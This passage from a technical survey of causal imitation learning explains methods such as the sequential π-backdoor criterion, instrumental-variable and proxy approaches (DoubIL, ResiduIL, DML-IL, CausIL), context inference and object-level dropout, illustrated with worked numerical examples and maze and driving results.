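A graph that fails the criterion may still allow imitation for the probabilities that actually hold. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, an observed variable S through which the action's whole effect on the reward passes. A learner that reproduces the expert's distribution of S also reproduces the distribution of rewards. If both the action and S are yes-or-no variables, the solution is:

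π(X = 1) = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))]

For example, suppose S equals 1 in 60% of the expert's runs, and would equal 1 in 30% of runs if the action were always 0 and in 80% if it were always 1. The learner should then choose action 1 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. (The paper prints the formula with the two actions swapped.)

The method works only if the graph lets you calculate the two do-terms from recordings. In a test where one of the variables was an image of a handwritten digit, the method's reward distribution had an L1 distance of 0.0634 from the expert's, compared with 0.1900 for cloning.

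Graphs can also leave out useful knowledge, such as when an arrow matters only in some situations. A speed limit, for example, doesn't influence a driver stuck in traffic. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* proves that deciding imitability with such knowledge is NP-hard, so no efficient general procedure is likely to exist.

### Several decisions in a row

Most tasks involve more than one action, and a learner's early mistakes can affect its later inputs. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to tasks with a sequence of actions.

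In an invented example, a warehouse expert hears on the radio which of two doors a truck will come to and parks a forklift beside that door. When the truck arrives, the expert opens the door beside the forklift. The run succeeds if the truck is at the open door. The learner has no radio, but it can see the forklift, and it can see the truck once the truck arrives.

| Rule for opening a door | Accuracy on the recordings | Success after guessing where to park |
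|---|---|---|
| Open the door beside the forklift | 100% | 50% |
| Open the door where the truck is | 100% | 100% |

Both rules fit the recordings, because the expert always parks at the right door. The expert uses the forklift rule, so a policy that uses the same inputs as the expert is the worse of the two.

The graph has the arrows radio → parking, radio → truck, parking → forklift position → door, door → success and truck → success. Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-backdoor criterion works backwards from the last action. For each action, it uses a graph in which all later actions already follow the learner's policy. The action passes if either of these conditions holds:

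- The variables the learner conditions on close every path between the action and the reward, once the arrows leaving the action are deleted.
- The action no longer has any effect on the reward.

Conditioning on the truck closes the path door ← forklift position ← parking ← radio → truck → success, so the door passes. If the graph is changed so that the door depends only on the truck, parking no longer affects success, so it passes too, even though the learner had to guess.

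Conditioning the door on the forklift's position would also close that path, so the door would pass on its own. But parking would then still affect success, and the learner cannot close the path parking ← radio → truck → success because it parks before the truck arrives. Whether an earlier action passes therefore depends on the inputs chosen for a later one. If the truck arrived only after the door opened, no choice of inputs would work.

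Kumor and colleagues prove that an expert is imitable over several actions if and only if such a series of adjustment sets exists. Their algorithm, FindOx, searches for one in polynomial time, whereas trying every combination would take exponential time. In the warehouse, FindOx begins with the door and finds that the forklift's position could separate the door from the reward. It then moves back through the graph, replacing the forklift's position with the parking decision, and then that decision with the truck. After that, the learner's earlier mistakes can't influence the door.

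They tested the criterion on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four small graphs. In a graph where a later action can make up for an earlier guess, the learner's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04% when the learner used the right inputs, 0.27% when it used the expert's inputs that it could see, and 0.26% when it used everything it could see. In a graph that is not imitable, the average gap was only 0.19%. The criterion has to hold for even the worst model compatible with a graph, so cloning can still do well on a particular task whose graph fails it.

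### Improving on the expert, and bounding what is unknown

Matching a mediocre expert is a low target. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the graphical approach from behaviour cloning to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's reward. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), the resulting policy can consistently outperform the expert, provided the designer knows something about the form of the reward.

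For example, suppose the reward always falls with more collisions and longer journeys, but nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. The expert averages two collisions per 1,000 trips and 40 minutes per trip. A policy that averages one collision and 40 minutes is better under every reward of this form. If it averages one collision and 45 minutes, whether it is better depends on how the reward weighs the two. The graph is still needed to work out how a new policy would change collisions and journey times when hidden variables influenced the recorded data.

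In some cases, the recordings cannot determine that effect exactly but can limit it to a range, which is called partial identification. Suppose the expert turned left on 70% of recorded visits to a junction and reached the exit on 80% of those visits. If a learner always turned left, the visits where the expert did so would contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to its chance of reaching the exit. On the other 30%, the expert may have turned right because of something hidden, so turning left could have succeeded every time or never. The learner's chance of reaching the exit is therefore between 0.56 and 0.86. Ranges are narrower for actions the expert chose often, and a cautious learner can plan for the worst values in them.

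*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies partial identification to imitation because a detailed causal graph may not be available. It assumes the general structure of a Markov decision process, in which each state depends directly only on the previous state and action. Its two algorithms extend GAIL and are guaranteed to reach expert performance. The designer has to specify less of the graph, but must still be right that the task has this structure.

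### How the compass opens a false path

In the route example that Tagor and colleagues use against reweighting, the graph contains the path

route ← direction faced → compass ← wind → success.

The compass is a collider, so the path through it is closed unless the policy uses the compass. With wind in a quarter of the recorded runs, these are the possible cases.

| Compass points to | Expert takes | Wind | Share of runs |
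|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered route | Sheltered route | Calm | 6/12 |
| Sheltered route | Exposed route | Windy | 1/12 |
| Exposed route | Exposed route | Calm | 3/12 |
| Exposed route | Sheltered route | Windy | 2/12 |

Over all runs, the expert's choice is independent of the wind, because the air is calm 75% of the time whichever route the expert takes. But once the compass reading is fixed, the wind can be inferred exactly from the choice. For example, when the compass points to the exposed route and the expert takes it, the air is always calm and the expert always succeeds.

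A learner that follows the compass doesn't get this benefit, because its choice doesn't depend on the direction the expert would have faced. When its compass points to the exposed route, there is wind in two cases out of five, so it succeeds only 60% of the time. This is why it falls short of the expert's 0.75 even under the original wind. When it is windy three quarters of the time, there is wind in six out of seven cases with the same compass reading.

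Without the compass, the cloned policy takes the sheltered route at random two times in three, as the expert does, and matches the expert's success rate however often the wind blows. The fixed policy that always takes the sheltered route does better than the expert in strong wind, but the criterion doesn't guarantee this. If the expert had taken the exposed route two times in three, always choosing the expert's more common action would have given a success rate of 0.25 in strong wind, compared with 0.417 for the expert.

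### A sliding window for long tasks

A simulated robot may take 1,000 or 2,000 actions in a run, so a graph of the whole run has thousands of variables. The adjustment sets also grow as the run gets longer, which gives the policy more and more inputs. Tagor and colleagues shorten the problem:

1. Draw the graph for only k + 1 steps and run FindOx on it.
2. Reuse the resulting adjustment sets at every later step, shifted in time.
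3. Drop anything more than k steps old.

They prove that the shortened sets satisfy the sequential criterion under two assumptions. Time-homogeneity means that the same mechanisms operate at every step. Bounded influence means that each variable's "extended parents" lie within the last k steps. A variable's extended parents are its direct causes, any variables connected to it through a chain of hidden common causes, and the direct causes of those connected variables.

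In a March 2026 draft, Tagor and colleagues required only that no single arrow span more than k steps. Their July version gives a counterexample in which hidden causes link each action to the next and each observation to the next. Every link spans one step, but a one-step window still fails because conditioning on the colliders inside it opens a path through an action just outside it.

They conclude that this example needs a window of at least two steps. But the example specifies hidden links at every step, so a two-step window leaves open a similar path through the action before that, and no window shorter than the whole run is enough. The July assumption correctly rules out such a system, because the system's extended parents reach back to the start.

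Tagor and colleagues argue that physics-based simulators satisfy both assumptions because hidden forces affect only nearby time steps. That may be optimistic for the wind they use, which stays constant for stretches and so affects many neighbouring steps. They acknowledge that persistent hidden goals or slowly drifting dynamics would violate the bound. In their tests on a large maze, history windows of one to ten steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

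### Results in the mazes

Tagor and colleagues tested the approach in simulated mazes. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through gusts of wind. The learner cannot observe which way the robot's body faces, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. In HumanoidMaze, a two-legged robot walks through earth tremors, which disturb its vibration sensor. The hidden disturbances changed between training and testing.

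The causal methods left out the disturbed sensor and used the windowed adjustment sets, while the ordinary methods used every visible variable. Causal BC is behaviour cloning on the adjustment sets, and Causal GAIL gives its discriminator only the variables in those sets and the action.

The other two methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, learn a value function that estimates future reward. SQIL gives each expert step a reward of 1 and each learner step a reward of 0. A state therefore has a high value if the learner can get back to the expert's path from it, which helps the learner recover after drifting away. IQ-Learn fits the value function directly, so that the reward implied by that function is high on the expert's steps.

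| Method | AntMaze-Medium | AntMaze-Large | HumanoidMaze-Medium | HumanoidMaze-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal BC | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best non-causal method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

In AntMaze, every non-causal method failed completely, so success depended on removing the compass. The choice of algorithm also mattered, as Causal BC drifted off course in the larger maze and Causal GAIL rarely got far enough to learn the end of the route. Causal IQ-Learn beat the expert by three percentage points on AntMaze-Large, but this lead is small relative to the standard error of 1.6 points on each figure. On HumanoidMaze-Large, the expert usually failed and most methods had only 100 test runs,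 so the differences there mean little.

The causal methods also succeeded in the mazes although the theory does not guarantee it. The mazes do not meet the condition for exact imitation because the learner cannot observe its orientation, but position, joint angles and velocities evidently contained enough information to navigate.

Training scores did not predict the failures. When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the causal and non-causal versions earned similar returns, and the non-causal ones sometimes earned more. A search over masks that scores policies by their returns would therefore have had little basis for dropping the compass, unless its runs included different winds.

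The compass is not always harmful. Tagor and colleagues varied how far the wind turned it from the true heading.

| Success on AntMaze-Medium | 15% disturbance | 50% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 80.5% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 76.6% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.1% |
| IQ-Learn | 80.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 82.5% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

At 15%, plain GAIL scored 3.9 points higher than Causal GAIL. This is weak evidence that the compass helped, because Causal GAIL's results varied by 9.3 points across the four settings even though it never receives the compass reading. Keeping a mildly disturbed compass clearly did little harm to GAIL and IQ-Learn in this maze. It did more harm to behaviour cloning, which reached 47.7% with the compass and 80.6% without it. In the large maze at the same setting, the best non-causal method reached only 21.2%, while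 Causal SQIL reached 51.8%.

### Computing time and rollouts

Calculating the adjustment sets for a full run of 2,000 steps took 4.1 hours, compared with a few seconds for the window. That would be tolerable, since the calculation happens only once, before training. The more serious problem with full adjustment is that it gives the policy too many inputs.

Causal BC needs only recordings, but Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn need rollouts. Each trained for two million simulated steps, which is at least 2,000 runs in AntMaze, though Tagor and colleagues note that every algorithm reached its best version within the first million steps. If that many runs aren't possible, the relevant result on AntMaze-Large is Causal BC's 39.8%.

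### Who draws the graph?

The researchers built the maze environments, so they knew the true graph. Their experiments show how much it helps to exclude a sensor already known to be misleading, but they don't test whether an engineer could identify that sensor in an unfamiliar system. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists identifying causal structures among the field's main challenges. It also reports that an algorithm designed to ignore planted spurious features closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap in a simple balancing task, which suggests that ignoring a feature is easy once someone has labelled it as spurious.

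Suppose the engineer in the highway example with the left-lane car forgets the arrow from the weather to the reward. The path through the left-lane car then no longer reaches the reward, so that car's braking looks like a safe input. The braking also helps predict the expert's action, so the engineer has good reason to include it. The result is the policy whose distance from the expert was 0.2937 instead of 0.0018.

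Nobody can detect this mistake from the recordings, because the missing arrow points to the reward, which was not recorded, and the distribution of all the other variables is the same with or without that arrow. Methods that learn graphs from data can at best recover the relations among recorded variables, so knowledge of what affects the reward has to come from elsewhere.

Adding an unnecessary arrow is safer than leaving out a real one. If the engineer adds a direct arrow from the tail light to the reward, no adjustment set satisfies the criterion, although cloning on the front car's speed would have worked. But any set that satisfies the criterion in a graph with extra arrows also satisfies it in the true graph, because deleting arrows cannot open a path. An engineer who is unsure about an arrow should therefore draw it, at the risk of concluding that a feasible task is impossible.

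Tagor and colleagues suggest getting the graph from domain experts or estimating it from data, and they describe combining such estimation with policy learning as an open problem. The studies in which people named relevant objects, or a language model turned instructions into masks, offer partial evidence that people and language models can supply some of this knowledge. But a list of relevant features contains less information than a graph. A warehouse worker could say that the truck matters without mentioning the radio, which is what makes the forklift's position misleading.

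Kumor and colleagues consider the graph essential because a learner facing hidden variables needs some knowledge beyond its observations. Their argument is convincing for a learner that has only recordings. But an expert who knows the hidden variable and labels the learner's own runs can supply the missing information without a graph, as in Ortega and colleagues' prize example. Other methods instead make assumptions about the hidden variables, using instruments or, as in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), noisy measurements as proxies.

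## Replacing the graph with assumptions about hidden variables

An engineer who cannot draw the whole causal graph may still know something about the hidden variable, such as how quickly it changes. A gust of wind dies down within seconds, while the weather forecast a driver has heard stays the same for the whole drive. Several methods use a fact of this kind in place of most of the graph.

### Older states as instruments

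Suppose a pilot demonstrates flying a quadcopter in a straight line on a gusty day. A gust pushes the craft to the left and is still blowing at the next time step, so the recording shows the craft left of the line and moving further left. A cloned policy can learn this drift as if the pilot had intended it.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *What Would the Expert do(·)?*, proposed correcting such errors with an instrument, a tool that economists have used since the 1920s. An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the policy's input, is independent of the hidden noise, and influences the action only through that input. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, developed the idea for noise that affects more than one time step. In their model, the environment computes the state sₜ from the previous state and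 action, and the recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and each u is a fresh gust that lasts for two steps. The gust uₜ₋₁ changes the previous action, and through it the current state sₜ. It also changes the current action aₜ, so it confounds sₜ and aₜ. The previous state sₜ₋₁ came before that gust, so it can serve as the instrument.

An invented one-dimensional example shows the calculation. Let s be the craft's distance from the line, and let each action move it by that amount, so sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ. The pilot tries to remove half the distance at every step, which makes π_E(s) = −0.5s. The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then:

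- The position follows sₜ₊₁ = 0.5sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁. Since sₜ already contains uₜ₋₁, its covariance with the noise in aₜ is 1.
- The variance V of the position satisfies V = 0.25V + 2 + 1, so V = 4.
- The covariance between neighbouring positions is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3.

Ordinary regression of the action on the position gives a slope of (−0.5 × 4 + 1)/4 = −0.25, half the pilot's real correction. Two-stage regression avoids the bias:

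1. Regress sₜ on sₜ₋₁. The slope is 3/4, so the predicted position is 0.75sₜ₋₁.
2. Regress aₜ on the predicted position. Both gusts in aₜ are independent of sₜ₋₁, so the covariance of aₜ with sₜ₋₁ is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The slope is (0.75 × −1.5)/(0.75² × 4) = −0.5, which is the pilot's policy.

| Method | Estimated slope | Mean squared error on the recording | Mean squared distance from the line in the same wind |
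|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.25 | 1.75 | 8 |
| Two-stage regression | −0.50 | 2.00 | 4 |

As in the brake-light example, the worse policy predicts the recording better. These values already assume unlimited data, so more recordings would not help.

For nonlinear policies, the requirement becomes E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0, which means the policy's average error must be zero at every value of the instrument. Statisticians call this a conditional moment restriction. Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for it.

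DoubIL first clones the expert, then runs the clone in a simulator to generate fresh values of sₜ from each recorded sₜ₋₁. The noise in these values is unrelated to the noise in the recorded action. It then trains a second policy with a loss that must average the policy's actions over the simulated states before comparing them with the recorded action. The paper's pseudocode instead regresses each recorded action on a simulated state, which would give a slope of −0.28 in the example. Its appendix gives a correct loss, which averages over several simulated states.

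ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy against a second network, f, which tries to predict the policy's error from the previous state. The policy minimises and f maximises

E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ))f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

In the quadcopter example, the cloned policy's error averages −0.19sₜ₋₁, so f can predict it and the policy has to change. The correct policy's error is only noise that sₜ₋₁ does not predict.

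Both algorithms came closer to the expert's performance than behaviour cloning did on a simulated moon lander and two simulated walking robots. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert on the robots. The researchers added the noise themselves and knew how long it lasted. They also removed the lander's legs, because the recorded state did not include the leg joints. The experiments therefore test how well the algorithms work when their assumptions hold.

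### When the noise lasts longer than expected

The result depends on knowing how long the noise lasts. If each gust in the quadcopter example affected three actions instead of two, sₜ₋₁ would contain part of the noise in aₜ. Two-stage regression with sₜ₋₁ would then give a slope of −0.34, which is better than the −0.16 from ordinary regression but still wrong. Only sₜ₋₂ or an older state would give the correct slope of −0.5.

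A very old state is a safer choice, but it provides less information about the present one. Swamy and colleagues measure this weakness by κ, the largest ratio between a policy's real error and the error measured through the instrument. They prove that the policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most cκεT², where ε is the error measured through the instrument, T is the length of the run and c depends on the noise. With two-step gusts, κ is 1.33 for sₜ₋₁ and 2.67 for sₜ₋₂, so going back one more step doubles the bound.

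Recordings can only partly test the assumption. Swamy and colleagues show that the difference between the cloned policy and the instrument-based policy equals the average noise at each state, which is 0.25s in the example. A large difference suggests confounding. If instruments of different ages give different results, at least one is probably invalid.

Agreement between the estimates proves little, however. Suppose the wind has a constant strength w throughout each recording, but w differs between recordings. The craft settles at a distance of 2w, where the pilot's correction cancels the wind and the recorded action is zero. Ordinary regression and instruments of every age then all give a slope of 0, which produces a policy that never corrects its course.

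The noise must also be additive. If a gust changed how strongly the craft responded to the pilot, the average error of the correct policy need not be zero at each value of the instrument. Swamy and colleagues note that without additive noise, one can in general only bound the expert's policy. With this assumption, they can recover the policy in cases where the backdoor criteria find no adjustment set.

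### Noise that nobody sees and facts that only the expert sees

It makes sense to remove the influence of a hidden variable if it is noise, but to infer the variable if the expert used it. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, handle both kinds at once. In their airline pricing example, the experts who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and special events, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the margin.

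Write o for what only the expert sees and e for the noise that neither side sees. The recorded action is then aₜ = π_E(sₜ, oₜ) + eₜ. The learner cannot observe oₜ, so the best it can do is to average the expert's policy over the values that the history hₜ of states and actions makes likely:

π_h(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, oₜ) | hₜ]

Cloning the expert from the full history gives π_h(hₜ) + E[eₜ | hₜ]. The second term is a bias, because recent states and actions contain traces of the noise. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of noise from k steps earlier. Averaging over everything that could have followed the older history hₜ₋ₖ then removes the bias, which leaves

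E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The DML-IL algorithm trains one model to generate the last k steps from the older history, then fits the policy to the generated histories.

More than one policy can satisfy this restriction. Because hₜ includes the older history, a policy could ignore the last k steps, output the average action given hₜ₋ₖ, and still satisfy the restriction exactly. The designer has to exclude such policies by limiting how the network can use the older history. The paper bounds the shortfall from the expert by T²(cεν + 2δ), where ν measures the weakness of the instrument, much like κ, and δ measures how poorly the history reveals what the expert knew. If the permitted policies include a wrong one that satisfies the restriction, ν is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

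The experiments used 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each. DML-IL did best in the pricing task. Behaviour cloning scored close to a random policy with or without the history, and ResiduIL removed the noise but had no information about the season. DML-IL's lead shrank as k increased from 1 to 20. At k = 20 it scored close to ResiduIL, because demand changed about every 30 steps and a history 20 steps old contained little information about current demand. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots whose target speed only the expert could see.

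Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k generally cannot be verified from recordings, although independence tests can give indirect evidence against a particular instrument. They also consider the method unsuitable for much of healthcare, where confounding is typically not additive. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* places the approach in a wider family based on conditional moment restrictions, which also includes methods that use proxies (imperfect measurements of the hidden variable).

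### Combining the previous state with a noisy measurement

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* develops a proxy method called CausIL, which assumes that the expert acts on the current state and on a hidden variable from one step earlier, such as the grip of the road. The learner has a noisy measurement of that variable.

In an invented example, the road is icy in 30% of recorded moments. At low speed, the expert holds back if the road was icy one step earlier and accelerates if it was dry. The learner cannot see ice, but it records a warning light that is on in 90% of icy moments and 20% of dry ones, or 41% overall. These are the frequencies when the car is now slow:

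| Speed one step earlier | Expert holds back | Light was on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 76% |
| Fast | 40% | 48% |

If somebody set the speed to slow regardless of road conditions, the expert would hold back 30% of the time, which is the overall frequency of ice. Neither row shows this, because a slow car is evidence of ice when the driver knows about the ice.

The learner can still find the answer by looking for weights on the two rows that sum to 1 and reproduce the light's overall frequency of 41%. The weights are −0.25 and 1.25, since −0.25 × 76 + 1.25 × 48 = 41. Applying them to the expert's actions gives −0.25 × 80 + 1.25 × 40 = 30%. This works because the light depends only on the ice, so weights that reproduce the light's overall frequency also reproduce the overall frequency of ice, and hence the expert's response to it.

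The general formula is

P(A⁽ˢ⁾) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W)

A⁽ˢ⁾ is the expert's action under do(Sₜ = s), Z is the previous state and W is the measurement. Each term on the right is a matrix or column of recorded frequencies, and the last two together produce the weights. For continuous variables, CausIL replaces the matrices with a function fitted by a two-player procedure similar to ResiduIL's.

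The matrix P(W | Z, s) must be invertible, so the measurement's frequencies have to differ between the rows. If ice had been present in 62% of the moments in one row and 58% in the other, the light would have been on in 63.4% and 60.6%. The answer would still be 30% with these exact frequencies, but estimating the 60.6% as 61.6% would change it to 12%.

A researcher can detect from the recordings that a matrix is close to non-invertible, but cannot directly confirm that the hidden variable has no more values than the proxies can distinguish. If the road could also be wet, a light that is only on or off would generally not be enough. The method also requires that the measurement depend on the hidden variable and not on the speed. If the warning light came on more readily at high speed, the weights would no longer reproduce the frequency of ice.

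CausIL's final policy uses only the current state and picks the action with the highest probability under the intervention. In the example, it always accelerates from low speed. Later changes in the warning light cannot affect this policy, but it also cannot react to ice. Under the recorded conditions, a clone that uses the light may well agree with the expert more often. CausIL has the advantage when the relation between speed and ice changes, or when the sensor changes.

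The paper's simulations follow this pattern. Cloning from the state alone got worse when the dynamics changed, and cloning that included the measurement got worse when the sensor changed. CausIL stayed stable in both cases, though the change in dynamics left the hidden variable's overall frequency about the same.

A second experiment used hourly intensive care records, with lactate, a blood measurement, as the hidden variable. The data contained no treatment decisions, so the researchers generated the expert's actions with a rule that chose among three levels of treatment. CausIL again had lower error than cloning when the test patients had longer stays and more high lactate values, or when the lactate measurement changed. Because the researchers generated both the measurement and the expert's actions, the experiment does not show whether real sensors and doctors meet the assumptions.

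### Known sensor errors

Someone who has tested a sensor may already know how often it errs. In *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, Etesami and Geiger (2020) use such knowledge when the demonstrator, the recording equipment and the trained agent all have different sensors.

In a small example, half of all roads are icy, and a recording sensor reports ice or no ice correctly 80% of the time. The expert, who knows the truth, slows down on 74% of the roads that the sensor calls icy and on 26% of those it calls dry. If p and q are the expert's real rates of slowing down on icy and dry roads, then 0.8p + 0.2q = 0.74 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.26, which gives p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. An agent with a better sensor can use these rates instead of the 74% and 26% in the recording.

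The result depends on the assumed accuracy of the sensor. Assuming 90% accuracy, the same recording would give rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Any assumed accuracy from 74% to 100% gives rates between 0 and 1, so the recording is not enough to determine which accuracy is correct.

The abstract by Etesami and Geiger lists the available observations and prior knowledge of the sensors as the method's inputs. It does not mention the expert's reward, and the example above does not use one. The abstract therefore does not support the claim in some later accounts that the method needs this reward. The paper also addresses a separate task, inferring the effects of the demonstrator's actions, which would require data on the outcomes.

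### Inferring a context that stays fixed

Instrumental-variable methods assume that hidden noise fades over time. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the expert knows a context, θ, that is hidden from the learner and stays the same for the whole run. The learner can then infer θ as it acts.

Their rule for updating the learner's belief is

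p(θ | run so far) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)

The product contains only the environment's responses. Leaving out how likely the expert would have been to choose each action avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

In the paper's slot-machine example, the learner starts by giving each of the five machines a 20% chance of being the best. It plays machine 3 and loses, which lowers that machine's chance to 8% and raises each of the others to 23%. It then plays machine 1 and wins, which raises machine 1's chance to 47%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner averages these probabilities over its belief, so it plays machine 1 next with probability 0.6 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.53, or 34%.

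To use this rule, the learner must know how each context affects the environment and how the expert acts in each context. Vuorio and colleagues distinguish three settings by the data needed to learn both.

| Data | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | Each demonstration covers every state and action, again and again |
| Demonstrations and the learner's own exploration | The exploration covers them instead, and the expert's recorded transitions reveal the context |
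| Expert queries as well | For cases where the other conditions fail |

For example, if the expert always drives slowly on ice, the demonstrations don't show how a fast car behaves there, so a learner that skids cannot recognise the cause. The learner can fill this gap by exploring. But if ice has no visible effect on a slow car, the learner cannot tell which demonstrations took place on ice, so someone has to ask the expert.

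The version published later, *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on exploration. Its algorithm has three parts:

1. The learner explores without knowing the context. A network learns to summarise each run so far in a few numbers, from which a second network must predict the next state.
2. The first network infers the context of each expert demonstration.
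3. Behaviour cloning trains a policy that takes both the state and the inferred context as inputs.

The exploration data are needed because a network trained on expert runs would learn to infer the context from the expert's actions. At deployment, the learner alternates between updating its estimate of the context and acting on that estimate.

Recordings can show that a demonstration misses many states and actions, and exploration can show whether the environment varies from run to run. Neither can reveal a context that affects only the expert's choices, such as a private goal, so the method does not apply to such contexts. It can also fail if the context changes during a run, as in Vuorio and colleagues' example of a long drive across sections of road with different conditions.

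### Why cloning from history can get stuck

A designer might give cloning access to the full history in the hope that it learns to infer the context. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares such off-policy learning, which trains only on the expert's runs, with on-policy methods such as DAgger and GAIL, which train on the learner's own runs.

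In the slot-machine task, a small drop in feedback accuracy can turn cloning's success into failure. Suppose the learner always plays the machine it rates most likely to be the right one, and that machine is wrong. Self-delusion again multiplies the odds in the machine's favour by six with each play, which adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the logarithm of the odds. Feedback that is correct with probability q changes the logarithm by −(2q − 1)ln(q/(1 − q)) on average. At q = 0.90 the feedback subtracts 1.76, and the learner keeps playing the wrong machine. At q = 0.91 it subtracts 1.90, and the learner eventually abandons the machine.

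Swamy and colleagues found such sharp transitions in simulations with 2,000 plays per run. Where cloning failed, it repeated its first choice, which was right in one run out of five. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

They also prove bounds on the average shortfall per step in very long runs. For on-policy methods, the bound depends on the error that remains after a long time, while for off-policy methods it depends on the sum of all errors, including early ones. In some problems, the off-policy shortfall is about as large as its bound. The learner can match the expert only if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are reversible, which excludes cases such as a car driving off a cliff before the learner works out whether the road is icy.

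The evidence from control tasks is mixed. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Giving the learner five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse but did not make DAgger sharply worse. Vuorio and colleagues repeated one of these tasks with unlimited expert data and found that cloning matched DAgger. They suggest the earlier gap may have come from too little data rather than confounding. A clear gap appeared once they made the learner's speed signal random 20% of the time. This fits their finding that cloning suffers most when the environment is noisier than the expert, because the expert's actions are then the easier clue to the context.

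On that noisy task and two others, their exploration-based method clearly beat cloning. It matched DAgger on two of the three tasks and came close on the third, without querying the expert during training. It needed about 4,800 exploratory runs per task, a number the researchers did not try to reduce. GAIL, which should also work in theory, beat cloning on only one of the three tasks, even with four times as many runs per update.

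## Working from recorded demonstrations alone

A designer who has only demonstrations, with no exploration, expert queries or rewards, can still train the policy to depend less on a suspected shortcut.

Such methods most often target one shortcut, which is relying on the expert's previous action. People tend to continue what they are doing, so the last action predicts the next one well. A policy that sees several recent frames can often infer the last action from them, even if that action is not an input. Once in control, the policy may repeat its own last action, which researchers call the copycat problem. Removing the history is not a general solution, because a single frame may not show how fast things are moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that policies with only one observation performed poorly for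 this reason.

### Hiding the history in half of the examples

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving. One of its inputs was an overhead image with the car's past positions drawn as a trail of points. They warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, in which case it would never begin to slow on the road. To prevent this, they used a form of dropout that erased the trail in half of the training examples and left only the car's current position, so the network had to predict the expert's behaviour from other information.

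In the brake-light example, this fixes only part of the problem. Suppose the designer makes the light appear unlit in a random half of the training frames. On average, 12.5 frames now combine a pedestrian with an unlit light, and the expert brakes in 9.5 of them, so the best prediction there changes to "brake". But when the light is visibly on and the road is empty, the expert still brakes in two frames out of three. The new policy therefore brakes whenever it sees a pedestrian or a lit brake light, so it never drives away once it has stopped, like the DAgger learner on its second drive.

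The repair also depends on a hidden light looking the same as an unlit one. If the network received a separate signal for "hidden", it could keep relying on the light whenever it was visible. Erasing the trail in ChauffeurNet helps in the same way, because an erased trail looks like the trail of a car that has not moved.

Bansal and colleagues combined dropout with other changes, because cloning alone produced a car that got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. They added examples in which they shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, with a smooth path back to the expert's route. They also penalised predicted collisions, and the final network drove a real car.

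### Hiding whole objects

When the input is an image, ordinary dropout hides individual units of the network, but neighboring units may still show the same object. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) proposes OREO, which hides all the units belonging to an object at once.

OREO first trains an autoencoder that assigns one of 512 codes to each position in a compressed version of the image. Positions that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During cloning, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped, and a mask M hides every position with a dropped code. The loss is

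L = −log π(aₜ | f(sₜ) ⊙ Mₜ)

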